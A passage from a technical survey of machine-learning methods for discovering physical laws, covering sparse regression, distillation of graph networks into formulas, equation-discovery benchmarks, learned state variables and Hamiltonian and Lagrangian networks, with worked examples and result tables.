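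The rates of change are often the hardest input to obtain. Suppose that a camera takes 100 frames per second and each position has an error of about a millimetre. An acceleration calculated from three successive frames then has an error of about 24 metres per second squared, more than twice the acceleration of a falling stone. Brunton and colleagues smooth the data first. *A toolkit for data-driven discovery of governing equations in high-noise regimes* (2021) describes an alternative, which is to fit the law in integrated form. For the oscillator, this is

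v(t₂) − v(t₁) = −2∫x dt − 0.3∫v dt

with both integrals running from t₁ to t₂. This equation contains no acceleration, and integrating averages out much of the noise that differentiating would amplify.

Brunton and colleagues wrote that their only assumption about the law's structure was that it has few terms. Later accounts add conditions. *Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018) requires that the researcher has measured the right variables and that the list is rich enough to express the law. If the experimenter had recorded only the weight's position, the accelerations at x = 0 would have ranged from 0.4 to −0.3, and no function of x could have fitted them. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) gives the central assumption as sparsity in a suitable list of candidates. According to *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*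 (2019), the choice of list typically reflects some knowledge of the system.

An unsuitable list can produce a wrong law that fits very well. Suppose that the candidates for the Sun's pull are 1, r and r², and that a planet's distance varies between 0.9 and 1.1, roughly the proportion by which Mars's distance varies. The formula

6 − 8r + 3r²

matches 1/r² to within half a per cent over this whole range. It has only three terms, all with large coefficients, so no reasonable threshold would remove them. At r = 2, it gives a pull eight times too strong.

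### Formulas from a trained network

Evolutionary searches become impractical when the data contain many variables. Cranmer and colleagues avoided this by first training a neural network and then searching for formulas for its parts, a procedure often called distillation. Suppose a law consists of two functions, one inside the other, and finding each requires testing a billion formulas. Finding both together would require testing every pair, or a billion billion combinations. If a network has already learned the two functions in separate parts, two searches of a billion formulas each are enough.

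The researchers used a graph network, which treats each body as a node and each pair of bodies as a connection. One part of the network takes the properties of two bodies and calculates a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages that arrive at a body, and another part converts the sum into the body's acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, because the forces on a body add up and the total determines its acceleration. They trained the network on simulated accelerations without showing it any forces.

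The messages resembled forces only when Cranmer and colleagues kept them compact. The table gives the R² for how well the true forces accounted for the most variable message components:

| Simulated force, in two dimensions | 100 components | 2 components | 100, with a penalty for using many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity, 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

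Limiting the messages to two components works well, but it requires knowing in advance that forces in a plane have two components. With the penalty, the network can find this number during training, and it did for gravity and springs but apparently not for charges.

Cranmer and colleagues then ran Eureqa on the messages. For gravity in three dimensions, one component came out as

(0.021Δx − 0.077Δy) m₂ / r³

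where Δx and Δy are the separations along two axes and m₂ is the mass of the body exerting the pull. The formula mixes two components of the force because nothing in the training ties a message to a particular axis. It omits the mass of the body being pulled, which cancels out of that body's acceleration. The method also recovered a force that switches on only beyond a distance of 2. It did not always succeed, especially when the messages were not compact.

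### Gravity from thirty years of orbits

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied distillation to the solar system. They used the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained a graph network on the first thirty years and kept the last three for testing. They didn't give the network the bodies' masses, but gave each body an adjustable number. The network divided the total force on the body by that number to get its acceleration.

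The network's predictions were moderately good. The squared relative error in acceleration averaged about 0.2 per cent, so a typical prediction was off by 4 or 5 per cent, and the predicted orbits drifted from the true ones after several months. PySR then searched for a formula that reproduced the network's forces at 500 sample points. It could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and it tested more than a hundred million formulas. The highest score went to

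**F** = −G M₁M₂**r** / r³

which is Newton's law of gravitation.

The adjustable numbers were close to the true masses, with an average error of 9.1 per cent. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the network's force calculation with the formula and fitted the masses again, which reduced the error to 1.6 per cent. With these masses, the formula predicted the last three years as well as Newton's law does with the correct masses. It was more accurate than the network it came from, because the preference for a short formula had removed the network's small errors.

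A body's mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies, so most of the masses that remained inaccurate belonged to bodies that hardly disturb any other body in the data, such as Venus, which has no moon, and Saturn's small moon Phoebe.

Lemos and colleagues state their assumptions openly. The network received only the relative positions of the bodies, so its forces could not depend on where the solar system is. They rotated the data at random during training, which trained the network to treat all directions alike. They built in Newton's second law by having the network divide force by mass, and his third law by making the forces between two bodies equal and opposite. They also assumed that the total force is the sum of the forces from pairs of bodies, and they supplied distances and forces on logarithmic scales. The transformers that failed to yield the law of gravitation were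 trained without any of these aids.

The third law was essential for finding the masses. Without it, the adjustable numbers could have been the squares of the masses, for example, and the force calculation could have used their square roots to produce the same accelerations. When the forces that Jupiter and Saturn exert on each other have to be equal, the adjustable numbers must be proportional to the masses. The program then only had to find how the force depends on the masses and the distance.

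The data that Lemos and colleagues describe as real observations came from HORIZONS, a service of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Like the asteroid orbits that Ibata and colleagues used, these positions are the output of a model that already includes gravity. The task was still harder than most simulated tests, because the masses were unknown, many small bodies were missing, and the forces varied over several orders of magnitude. The experiment is good evidence that distillation works, but it adds no evidence for Newton's law.

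### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also tried distillation where nobody knew the answer. Dark matter, the invisible substance that makes up about 85 per cent of the matter in the universe, gathers into clumps called halos. They wanted to predict a halo's overdensity δ, which is the amount by which the density there exceeds the average, as a fraction of the average. Their data covered 215,854 halos. The network connected every pair of halos less than about 150 million light years apart, and only one component of its messages turned out to carry information. The search for formulas gave

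δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

where Mᵢ is the halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is its distance from halo j, the sum runs over the neighbouring halos, and C₁ to C₇ are fitted constants. The influence of a neighbour therefore grows with its mass and fades with distance.

The formula's average error was 0.088. A hand-designed formula that added up the masses within a fixed distance had an error of 0.121, and guessing the same value for every halo gave an error of 0.421. The comparison somewhat favours the new formula, because it has seven adjustable constants and the hand-designed one has three. A second formula from the same method used the halos' speeds instead of their masses and had an error of 0.120. It could be useful to astronomers, who can observe speeds more directly than masses.

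Cranmer and colleagues also repeated the procedure after removing the densest fifth of the halos from the training data, and obtained a formula of the same form. The formula generalized better than the network, as one would hope of a physical law. Its error was slightly higher than the network's on the training halos (0.081 versus 0.063) but much lower on the dense ones (0.089 versus 0.142).

The formula that Cranmer and colleagues call a new law has a narrow basis. All the halos, including the dense ones, came from a single moment in one simulation, whose programmers had already supplied the law of gravity. The formula summarises a consequence of that law that is hard to derive by hand, but it could not have shown that the law itself was a simplification.

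### What each method needs

The methods differ in what the researcher must provide, and so in the mistakes that they allow:

| Method | What the user supplies | What the method finds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | Variables, permitted operations, and a rule for weighing error against length | A short formula of any form that the operations allow | Noise hides small terms; a missing variable leads to a convoluted substitute; long formulas take too long to find |
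| Search restricted by units | The same, plus the units of all variables and constants | A formula with consistent units | Leaving out a constant such as G excludes the true law; ratios without units remain unrestricted |
| Sparse regression | The full state, its rates of change, candidate terms and a threshold | The terms that matter and their coefficients | Noise swamps the rates of change; a missing variable leaves contradictory data; wrong terms imitate a missing one; a high threshold removes small real terms |
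| Distillation | A network whose parts match the supposed mechanism, plus what an evolutionary search needs | A formula for each part, and hidden properties such as masses | Messages with too many components do not resemble forces; the formula may copy the network's errors; the data may not fix every hidden property |

### Benchmarks for equation discovery

The programs' successes come mostly from cases their developers chose, so researchers have built shared sets of problems. Udrescu and Tegmark's collection of formulas from the Feynman Lectures was an early standard, but these formulas appear in textbooks that language models were trained on. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, found that a language model's error on these formulas fell suddenly within the first few attempts, which suggests that it had memorized them. Newer benchmarks therefore rearrange known formulas,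 invent terms or keep the answers secret.

The scores depend heavily on what counts as success:

| Problems | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranged physics formulas, April 2025 | The right form, ignoring constants | 31.5% |
| 1,000 secret formulas, June 2026 | The right formula, apart from a constant factor or offset | 29% |
| Feynman formulas with realistic values, October 2026 | R² above 0.999 | 63.8% |
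| Known formulas with invented terms, October 2026 | Every test prediction within 1% | 79.1% |

PySR achieved the result on secret formulas. Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested five programs on these formulas with default settings. The program gplearn recovered 5 per cent of the formulas, and the other three recovered essentially none. They conclude that most programs fit curves well but recover equations poorly.

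Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the two highest scores in *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery*, using a language model that chooses among 33 numerical tools. Both scores measure how well an equation fits the data, not whether it is the correct equation, so the quadratic that imitates 1/r² between 0.9 and 1.1 would pass both tests on that range. Li and colleagues developed their tools partly on the problems with invented terms but kept the Feynman formulas out of development, so the 63.8 per cent on the Feynman formulas is better evidence. The best earlier program had scored 44.6 per cent.

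Most of the improvement came from the tools. Without them, the untrained language model solved none of the problems with invented terms. A simple program that ran the tools in a fixed order, without a language model, solved 77.5 per cent. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) also found a modest benefit from using a language model to guide another program, PySR. The share of PySR's predictions within 10 per cent of the true value rose from 92.2 to 95.8 per cent.

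Recovering the formula itself remains difficult. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reported that the methods it compared on LLM-SRBench found the right form in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. This doesn't necessarily mean programs have got worse since 2025, because a different language model judged whether the formulas matched.

Historical measurements are harder still. Aldeia and colleagues ran 25 programs, 30 times each, on 12 small datasets that included planetary orbits and the brightness of pulsating stars. Only one program retrieved a known physical law, Henrietta Leavitt's relation between a pulsating star's period and its brightness. For Kepler's six planets, the result closest to his third law was

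P = 1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

with periods and distances on rescaled axes. Its R² rounds to 1.00. But the function tanh never exceeds 1, so the formula sets an upper limit of roughly 40 years on the period of any planet, and Uranus takes 84. For Newton's law of gravitation, with 30 simulated measurements and 10 per cent noise, the closest formula left out the distance altogether.

The same benchmark contained eight data points for the Titius–Bode rule, which has no known law behind it. A program still fitted them with an exponential formula, again with an R² of 1.0. A high score on a few points is therefore weak evidence of an underlying law. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes similar trouble in cosmology, where most of 12 methods performed poorly on 28 datasets.

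The length of the formula is the main obstacle for PySR, more than noise or a shortage of data. Kahlmeyer and colleagues found that it recovered nearly all the Feynman formulas with one to three operations and almost none with more than 13. The expression m₁m₂/r² takes three operations if the distance r is a variable, but ten if the program has only the coordinates of the two bodies, because it must first build r² from three subtractions, three squares and two additions.

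## Finding the variables a law needs

A law relates quantities, so every method of extracting equations starts with a choice of which quantities to use. The gravitational formula, for example, takes three operations instead of ten only if someone has already chosen the distance between the bodies as a variable. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), a review, notes that the vast majority of data-driven methods rely on state variables that researchers already know, such as the position and velocity of a rigid body.

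Raw observations rarely contain the variables a law needs. Each frame of a 128 by 128 pixel colour video contains 49,152 numbers. The state of a swinging pendulum consists of two numbers, its angle and its angular velocity, and neither is among the 49,152. A program must work out the angle from many pixels at once, and the velocity from at least two frames.

Mass is harder to find. As with a planet's orbit, the way a ball falls in a vacuum does not reveal its mass, which shows only when bodies affect one another. When two balls collide head-on, their velocities change by amounts that satisfy

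Δv₁ / Δv₂ = −m₂ / m₁

If ball A's velocity changes twice as much as ball B's when they collide, and B's changes three times as much as ball C's when those two collide, then A's will change six times as much as C's when A and C collide. One number per ball, its mass, accounts for the ratio in every pair. Energy is even less directly observable than mass. For a ball thrown upwards, ½v² and gh both vary throughout the flight, and physicists compute their sum because it stays constant.

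### Compressing observations into a few numbers

Iten and colleagues designed a network, SciNet, to find such quantities for itself. They modelled it on a physicist who watches an experiment, writes down a few numbers, and later answers questions from those notes alone. One test used simulated recordings of a damped oscillator, whose position x obeys

m d²x/dt² = −κx − b dx/dt

where κ is the stiffness of the spring and b the strength of the friction. The procedure has four steps:

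1. An encoder network receives 50 positions from the first five seconds and turns them into three numbers.
2. The researchers supply a question, in this case a time up to ten seconds after the start.
3. A decoder network receives the three numbers and the question, but not the recording, and predicts the position at that time.
4. The training program adjusts both networks to reduce the error of the answer plus a penalty on the three numbers.

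To apply the penalty, the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. Each number then adds

(β/2)(μ² + σ² − ln σ²)

to the loss, where β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is smallest when μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every recording, but the number is then pure noise and tells the decoder nothing. Using a number lowers the loss only if it improves the predictions by more than it costs. Iten and colleagues show that the penalty also limits how strongly the numbers depend on one another.

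SciNet's typical error was below 2 per cent of the oscillator's amplitude. One of its three numbers varied almost linearly with b and another with κ, while the third stayed nearly constant. The network therefore used only two quantities, and separated them as a textbook does. But the researchers had varied κ and b independently and held the mass, amplitude and starting phase fixed, and they acknowledge that their results assume uncorrelated samples. If stiffer springs had also had more friction, a penalty that favours independent numbers would no longer have favoured κ and b.

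### Angles seen from the Sun

In the planetary test, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth and had to predict them for the following weeks. The data were 3,665 simulated weekly observations from Copernicus's lifetime. This version could store only two numbers and could update them each week only by adding a constant to each. Its errors were below 0.4 per cent of a full turn. The two stored numbers were combinations of the Earth's and Mars's angles as seen from the Sun. Iten and colleagues compare this result to Copernicus's conclusion that the planets circle the Sun.

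The set-up made angles measured from the Sun the easy answer. The simulated planets moved on circles at constant speed, so as seen from the Sun, the Earth advances 6.90 degrees every week and Mars 3.67. As seen from the Earth, Mars periodically reverses direction, so its angle can't advance by a constant step. The other input, the direction from the Earth to the Sun, hardly needed converting. It is exactly opposite to the Earth's direction as seen from the Sun, so it also advances by 6.90 degrees a week. The network had to find only the steady angle behind Mars's uneven motion.

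The real Mars moves on an ellipse. Its angle as seen from the Sun advances by about 4.4 degrees a week when the planet is closest to the Sun and 3.1 degrees when it is farthest away. By Kepler's second law, the area swept out by the line from the Sun to Mars grows by the same amount every week. With precise enough data, the same restriction would have favoured the swept area over the angle. Iten and colleagues recognise that some systems may have no variables that change so simply. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (Li, Gu and Wu, 2024) extended SciNet with a network that learns a differential equation, so that it could find the variables and their equations together.

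### Counting variables from video

The designers of SciNet chose how many numbers it could store. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to work out how many were needed from video. They first trained a network to compress two consecutive frames into 64 numbers and predict the next two frames from them. A pendulum needs far fewer than 64 numbers to describe it, so the points defined by the network's 64 numbers lie on a surface of much lower dimension.

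Chen and colleagues estimated this dimension from the number of neighbours within a small distance r of a point, which grows as r^d, where d is the dimension. Doubling r doubles the number of neighbours on a curve, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by sixteen in four dimensions. A second network then compressed the 64 numbers into as many variables as the estimated dimension. Compressing the video that far in one step had failed because the network did not train properly.

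Chen and colleagues give these estimates for five systems with known answers:

| System | True number | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 |
| Object moving in a circle | 2 | 2.19 |
| Rigid double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 |
| Swing stick, a toy with two pivoting arms | 4 | 4.89 |
| Double pendulum with a spring as its first arm | 6 | 5.34 |

They rounded each estimate to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs, and got the right answer every time. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have given 5 for the last three systems, so the correct counts for those systems depended on a fact from mechanics that did not come from the video. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), the program also found 8 variables for an air dancer (an inflatable figure that sways over a fan), 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire, but nobody knows the true numbers.

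The four variables for the rigid double pendulum were hard to interpret. Two loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no good match. Still, the four clearly contained information about the state, because a small network could use them to estimate the arms' angles with errors of about 10 degrees and the angular velocities with errors of 88 and 127 degrees per second. Long forecasts that passed through the four variables also kept looking like a double pendulum, whereas forecasts that used 64 or 8,192 numbers soon became blurred or showed only empty background.

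Each time the researchers restarted the program, it found different variables but the same number of them. Columbia Engineering concludes that there are "alternative ways to describe the universe" and that people's choice of variables may not be perfect.

### Why prediction cannot choose the variables

There is a mathematical reason to expect different variables at each restart. Suppose a system's state x determines its future, but a network stores z = h(x) instead, where each value of z corresponds to exactly one value of x. One can convert z back to x, apply the usual law, and convert the result to the new variables. The predictions are identical, so both descriptions have the same loss if it measures only prediction error.

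An oscillator without friction shows what this does to a law. In suitable units, its position x and velocity v obey

ẋ = v,  v̇ = −x

Suppose that a learner stores q = v + x² instead of v. It loses no information, because v = q − x², but the law becomes

ẋ = q − x²,  q̇ = −x + 2xq − 2x³

A preference for short formulas would reject this version. It would not reject the mixture p = x + v and s = x − v, for which the law is

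ṗ = −s,  ṡ = p

The law in p and s is as short as the original, but a second experiment can distinguish the two pairs of variables. Without the spring, position and velocity obey ẋ = v and v̇ = 0, while p and s both change at the rate (p − s)/2, which is a longer law. An intervention can also distinguish them. A hammer tap immediately changes the velocity but not the position, whereas it changes both p and s.

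Requiring the variables to be statistically independent does not determine a unique set either. If two independent quantities x and y are normally distributed with the same spread, then (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 are independent too. The same problem arises with other distributions, because a learner could first transform each quantity to be normally distributed and then mix them. SciNet's separation of κ and b must therefore also reflect other biases in its design and training.

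A machine's law could therefore look nothing like the textbook's and still be the same law in other variables. To show that the machine's law exposes a human simplification, someone would have to translate between the two and find a case where their predictions differ. The unexplained variables of the double pendulum aren't evidence of missing physics, because the usual two angles and two angular velocities already determine its motion. For a fire or a lava lamp, a better choice of variables might still reveal a simple law that people have missed.

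Researchers have therefore added other requirements. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) favours variables that change smoothly, which makes their motion easier to model, and *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) looks for variables that people can interpret.

### Separate theories for separate domains

Wu and Tegmark relied on simplicity and reuse. Their agent learned from the motion of a ball through regions with different forces, such as a uniform pull in one and a spring-like force in another. It trained several small networks, which they call theories, and a classifier that learned where each theory applied, so no single network had to fit all the regions.

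To make the theories specialise, Wu and Tegmark replaced the average of their errors at each point with the harmonic mean. For two theories with errors e₁ and e₂, this is

2 / (1/e₁ + 1/e₂)

If the errors are 0.01 and 1, the result is 0.0198. Halving the smaller error reduces the result to 0.00995, while halving the larger one reduces it only to 0.0196. Training therefore mainly improves whichever theory is already better at that point.

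The agent then simplified each theory by counting the bits needed to write down its numbers and its errors. In one region it had learned coefficients such as −0.99999994 and 1.99999999. Replacing them with −1 and 2 shortened the theory from 212.7 bits to 55.6 and gave

x(t+2) = 2x(t+1) − x(t) + 0.010882

with a similar equation for the other coordinate. Theories from other regions had the same form with different constants, so the agent replaced the constant with an adjustable parameter. The result covers any uniform pull, and the parameter is a new quantity that measures its strength. The agent stored such theories and tried them first in new worlds.

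The agent solved 37 of 40 simulated worlds, and an ordinary network of similar size solved none. A world counted as solved only if its whole numbers and fractions were exactly right and its other constants were accurate to 10⁻⁴. The scores left out points near the boundaries between regions. The worlds also suited the method, because the agent received the ball's coordinates and, away from the boundaries, every force made the next position a linear function of the previous two. That relation would not be linear under inverse-square gravity. On double pendulums in two electric fields, the agent solved no case exactly, though it typically assigned about 91 per cent of the points to the right field.

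### Concepts that carry over between experiments

Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Newton*, made reuse across experiments the main test of a concept. Their program starts with three types of object: balls, springs and inclined planes. It receives the coordinates of balls, the distances between them, the lengths of springs, the time, and a description of how each experiment is arranged. It can add, subtract, multiply, divide, take whole-number powers and differentiate. Mass, force and energy are not on the list. Each trial has five steps:

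1. The program selects one experiment and a few concepts, balancing those that have recently led to discoveries against those it has seldom tried. A time limit keeps it to simple experiments at first.
2. It searches for combinations of the concepts that stay constant, or equal zero, within the measurement error.
3. It checks whether general laws from other experiments hold here. If one fails, it tries to repair the law by adding a simple term.
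4. It discards laws that follow from others.
5. It turns conserved quantities into new concepts, and proposes a law as general if it also holds in several other experiments.

The program defined mass by hanging different balls from the same spring and recording how far each one stretched it. It stored this procedure as part of the concept, so it could use a ball's measured mass in any other experiment with that ball. In some runs it defined mass by how fast a ball oscillated on a spring. Physicists call the first gravitational mass and the second inertial mass. The program detected that the two agreed and kept only one, but they agreed because the data were simulated with Newtonian equations.

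The program arrived at the concept of energy in stages. It found that elastic collisions conserve kinetic energy, then that this law fails when a spring is present. Adding a term for the energy stored in the spring made the law hold again, and further terms extended it to gravity near the ground and between celestial bodies.

Fang and colleagues tested the program on 46 simulated experiments with random measurement errors, from single balls to four balls joined by four springs. In runs of up to 1,200 trials, it found an average of about 90 concepts and 50 general laws. These included conservation of energy and momentum, the law of gravitation, and Newton's second law, apart from a factor of 2 due to a different convention. The order of discovery varied between runs, and the program still found the important laws when some experiments were removed at random.

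The results show that a program can construct mass and energy when its input contains neither. The claim that it had no prior physical knowledge is too strong. Someone had already divided the world into balls and springs, chosen coordinates, and arranged experiments that isolated one effect at a time. The program also had a rule for taking gradients along a constraint such as a slope, which its designers chose because it helps find laws of motion on surfaces.

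### Varying the system to isolate its variables

In *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used differences between systems to narrow the choice of variables. They trained an encoder on one recording of a system and made the decoder predict another recording of the same system from a different starting state. The encoder's summary could help the decoder only if it described something the two recordings shared, such as a fluid's viscosity (its resistance to flow). They chose the smallest summary that captured the differences between systems. It contained one number for each of two fluids with varying viscosity, and two for a chemical reaction model with two varying constants.

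For one of the fluids, the number rose or fell steadily with viscosity, and the predictions were sensible even at zero viscosity, which was absent from the training data. A version trained to predict only one step ahead failed to separate the viscosities, because over a single step viscosity mattered mainly at narrow shock fronts and ignoring it added little error. The training data must identify which recordings came from the same system, but it need not include any system's viscosity.

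Duffy, Fredriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning*, proved that varied conditions can rule out mixtures. To find r variables, their method needs recordings from r + 2 environments, in which the same variables occur with different typical values and spreads. For two variables c₁ and c₂, the logarithm of how much likelier an observation is in one environment than in another has the form

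A₁c₁² + A₂c₂² + B₁c₁ + B₂c₂ + constant

with no product c₁c₂. Rewriting this in terms of the sum and difference of c₁ and c₂ introduces a product unless A₁ equals A₂. If the environments differ enough, only the original variables avoid such products in every comparison. The data then fix the variables except for their order, scale and zero point.

The theorem assumes that each environment selects values of c₁ and c₂ separately. In their oscillator test, Duffy and colleagues used one environment with a stiffer spring and another with more friction, so their choice of environments already singled out stiffness and friction. The learned variables had an average correlation with the true ones of 0.895 in these environments and 0.708 on a broader sample, where 1 would be perfect. The theorem's guarantee applies to an ideal learner with unlimited data, and the trained network fell well short of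 that guarantee.

In *Discovering Physical Representation Languages*, Zhang and Xu (2026) asked what a learner can find out when it does not know what kind of quantity each reading represents. Gauss's law, for example, requires the total charge in a region, which is the sum of the charges in its parts, whereas a region's temperature is an average over its parts. If an experimenter divides every region into two equal parts, the sum is twice the average, so a change of units could hide the difference. In their tests with such equal divisions, the best possible guess was no better than chance. Dividing some regions into two parts and others into three reveals which readings add up.

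They also proved that no permitted experiment can resolve some ambiguities. For electromagnetic fields, a change in the scale of space can offset a change in the material's properties and leave all the readings the same.

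## Conserved quantities, imposed and discovered

Fang and colleagues' program found energy by searching for combinations of quantities that stay constant. Many other papers report networks that conserve energy, often because their designers built conservation in. Such a network would conserve something whatever data it received, so its behaviour isn't evidence that nature does the same. A search of recordings can provide evidence because it could fail to find a conserved quantity.

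### Networks that cannot help conserving

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, built conservation in through Hamilton's equations. These give a system's motion from a single function H of its positions q and momenta p:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For a weight on a frictionless spring, in suitable units, H is the energy ½q² + ½p², so the equations become dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q. An ordinary network would learn these two rates directly, whereas a Hamiltonian network takes q and p and outputs one number, H. Its loss measures how far the derivatives of H are from the measured rates.

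By the chain rule, H then stays constant along any path that the network predicts:

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt)
= (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

The proof assumes only that H depends on q and p alone, so an untrained network with random parameters would conserve its H just as exactly. Training determines only which function the network conserves.

Greydanus and colleagues compared Hamiltonian networks with ordinary ones on five tasks. In the table, prediction error is the error in the predicted rates of change at single moments. Energy error is the mean squared difference between the true energy and the energy along the network's predicted path.

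| Task | Prediction error, ordinary | Prediction error, Hamiltonian | Energy error, ordinary | Energy error, Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated spring | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.17 | 0.0004 |
| Simulated pendulum | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.025 |
| Two orbiting bodies | 0.00003 | 0.000003 | 0.063 | 0.00004 |
| Pendulum in simulated video | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.0093 | 0.00015 |
| Real pendulum | 0.0022 | 0.0060 | 0.39 | 0.014 |

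On most of the simulated tasks, the two networks predicted single moments equally well, but the ordinary network's small errors added up to a gain or loss of energy. For two orbiting bodies, its path completely diverged from the true one after one orbit. The Hamiltonian network kept the energy steady, but its path also drifted, though more slowly, so constant energy doesn't guarantee correct positions. With three bodies, both networks predicted the motion poorly.

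These networks may succeed mainly because of a built-in assumption other than conservation. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022) attributes their success to the assumption that a single second-order equation describes the system, meaning that the state determines an acceleration and velocity is the rate at which position changes. A simpler network with only this assumption also performed well, and it could handle systems that lose energy.

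A Hamiltonian network also needs the right momenta, which are not always mass times velocity. In a double pendulum, each momentum depends on the angles and velocities of both arms. *Forecasting Hamiltonian dynamics without canonical coordinates* (2020) describes a Hamiltonian network that received the angles and their rates of change instead of the angles and momenta. The motion it learned conserves some H but is not the motion of a double pendulum.

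Cranmer, Greydanus and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Neural Networks*, avoided this problem with a network that outputs the Lagrangian L, which depends on velocities instead of momenta. For one coordinate, the equation of motion for L gives the acceleration

q̈ = (∂L/∂q − q̇ ∂²L/∂q∂q̇) / (∂²L/∂q̇²)

For the spring, L is ½q̇² − ½q², so the numerator is −q, the denominator is 1, and q̈ = −q. The training program compares this acceleration with the measured one. This network also conserves a quantity by design, because q̇ ∂L/∂q̇ − L stays constant whenever L does not depend explicitly on time. On simulated double pendulums, the Lagrangian network and an ordinary one had almost the same prediction error, but over 100 time steps the Lagrangian network's energy was off by an average of 0.4 per cent of the maximum potential energy, compared with 8 per cent for the ordinary network.

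The learned L need not match the textbook one, since different Lagrangians, such as L and 2L, can produce the same motion. Rayamajhi and Singal (2026), in *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System*, trained networks that predicted an oscillator's acceleration well from Lagrangians that looked very different from the standard one. For the double pendulum, *Learning Relativistic Geodesics and Chaotic Dynamics via Stabilized Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) reports a network whose Lagrangian matched the standard one apart from a scale factor.

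### A pendulum with friction

Schmidt and Lipson had recorded the motion of the real pendulum in the table. Friction slowly reduced its energy, and the Hamiltonian network's prediction error was nearly three times the ordinary network's. Greydanus and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation, because their design assumes that a conserved quantity exists.

A damped spring shows what such a network learns instead. Suppose that the true law is

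dq/dt = p,  dp/dt = −q − γp

where γ is the strength of the friction. If the training states are spread evenly in all directions, the function H that fits the rates best by least squares is

H = ½q² + ½p² + ½γqp

In the true motion, this quantity shrinks as e^(−γt). With γ = 0.1, it falls to 37 per cent of its starting value after ten units of time, while the network keeps it at 100 per cent. More data would not help, because no choice of H can make the quantity fall. The network's designers assumed that H is conserved, so the H it learns is not evidence of a conserved quantity in nature.

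The Hamiltonian network still had the smaller energy error on the real pendulum, apparently because the friction was slight and the ordinary network's path drifted even further. But when Sosanya and Greydanus (2022) trained new networks on the same recording for *Dissipative Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, the ordinary network had the smaller energy error, 0.0012 compared with 0.010 for the Hamiltonian network.

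Sosanya and Greydanus added a second learned function D to account for friction:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p + ∂D/∂q,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q + ∂D/∂p

The damped spring's law follows exactly from H = ½q² + ½p² and D = −½γp². On a simulated spring with strong friction, the new network's prediction error was 0.00006, against 0.0001 for an ordinary network and 0.63 for a Hamiltonian one. The new network had trained on only one strength of friction, but Sosanya and Greydanus could also predict the motion at a different strength by multiplying the learned D by a constant.

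The data alone could not have guaranteed this last result. The functions H = ½q² + ½p² + ½γqp and D = −¼γ(q² + p²) give exactly the same motion as the pair above, but the motions differ once D is doubled in both pairs. Both pairs fit recordings made at one strength of friction equally well, so the network's success at other strengths must depend partly on its inductive biases.

Other designs restrict friction more tightly. *Learning dissipative Hamiltonian dynamics with reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2024) uses the form

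d**x**/dt = (J − R)∇H

where **x** is the state, the matrix J reproduces Hamilton's equations, and the matrix R represents friction. R must be positive semidefinite, which means that

dH/dt = −(∇H)ᵀR∇H

can never be positive. H may therefore fall or stay constant but cannot rise. Rayamajhi and Singal instead let H depend on time. For an oscillator of mass m, spring stiffness k and friction b, the Hamiltonian is

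H = e^(−bt/m) p²/2m + e^(bt/m) kq²/2

This H changes over time and does not equal the energy, so even a Hamiltonian network need not conserve anything. The momentum in this formula is the usual mass times velocity, multiplied by e^(bt/m), so an experimenter must already know the friction to supply that momentum.

### Counting what stays constant

In *AI Poincaré*, Liu and Tegmark (2020) looked for conserved quantities in recordings without assuming that any existed. If N numbers describe a system's state, each state is a point in an N-dimensional space, and the point traces a path as the system moves. Each independent conserved quantity reduces the dimension of the region the path can fill by one, so the number of conserved quantities is N minus the dimension of the region it fills.

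A frictionless oscillator's state consists of its position x and velocity v, so N is 2. Because ½x² + ½v² stays constant, the path is a circle. A circle has one dimension, so there is 2 − 1 = 1 conserved quantity. If nothing stayed constant, the path could cover the whole plane, and the count would be 2 − 2 = 0.

The program finds the dimension in four steps:

1. Rescale the recorded states so that they spread equally in every direction.
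2. Move each state by a random amount of typical size L.
3. Train a network to undo these moves. For the oscillator, a displaced point does not reveal which part of the circle it came from, so the best the network can do is to return it to the nearest point on the circle.
4. Starting from one recorded state, displace it and pull it back thousands of times, then measure how far the results spread in each direction.

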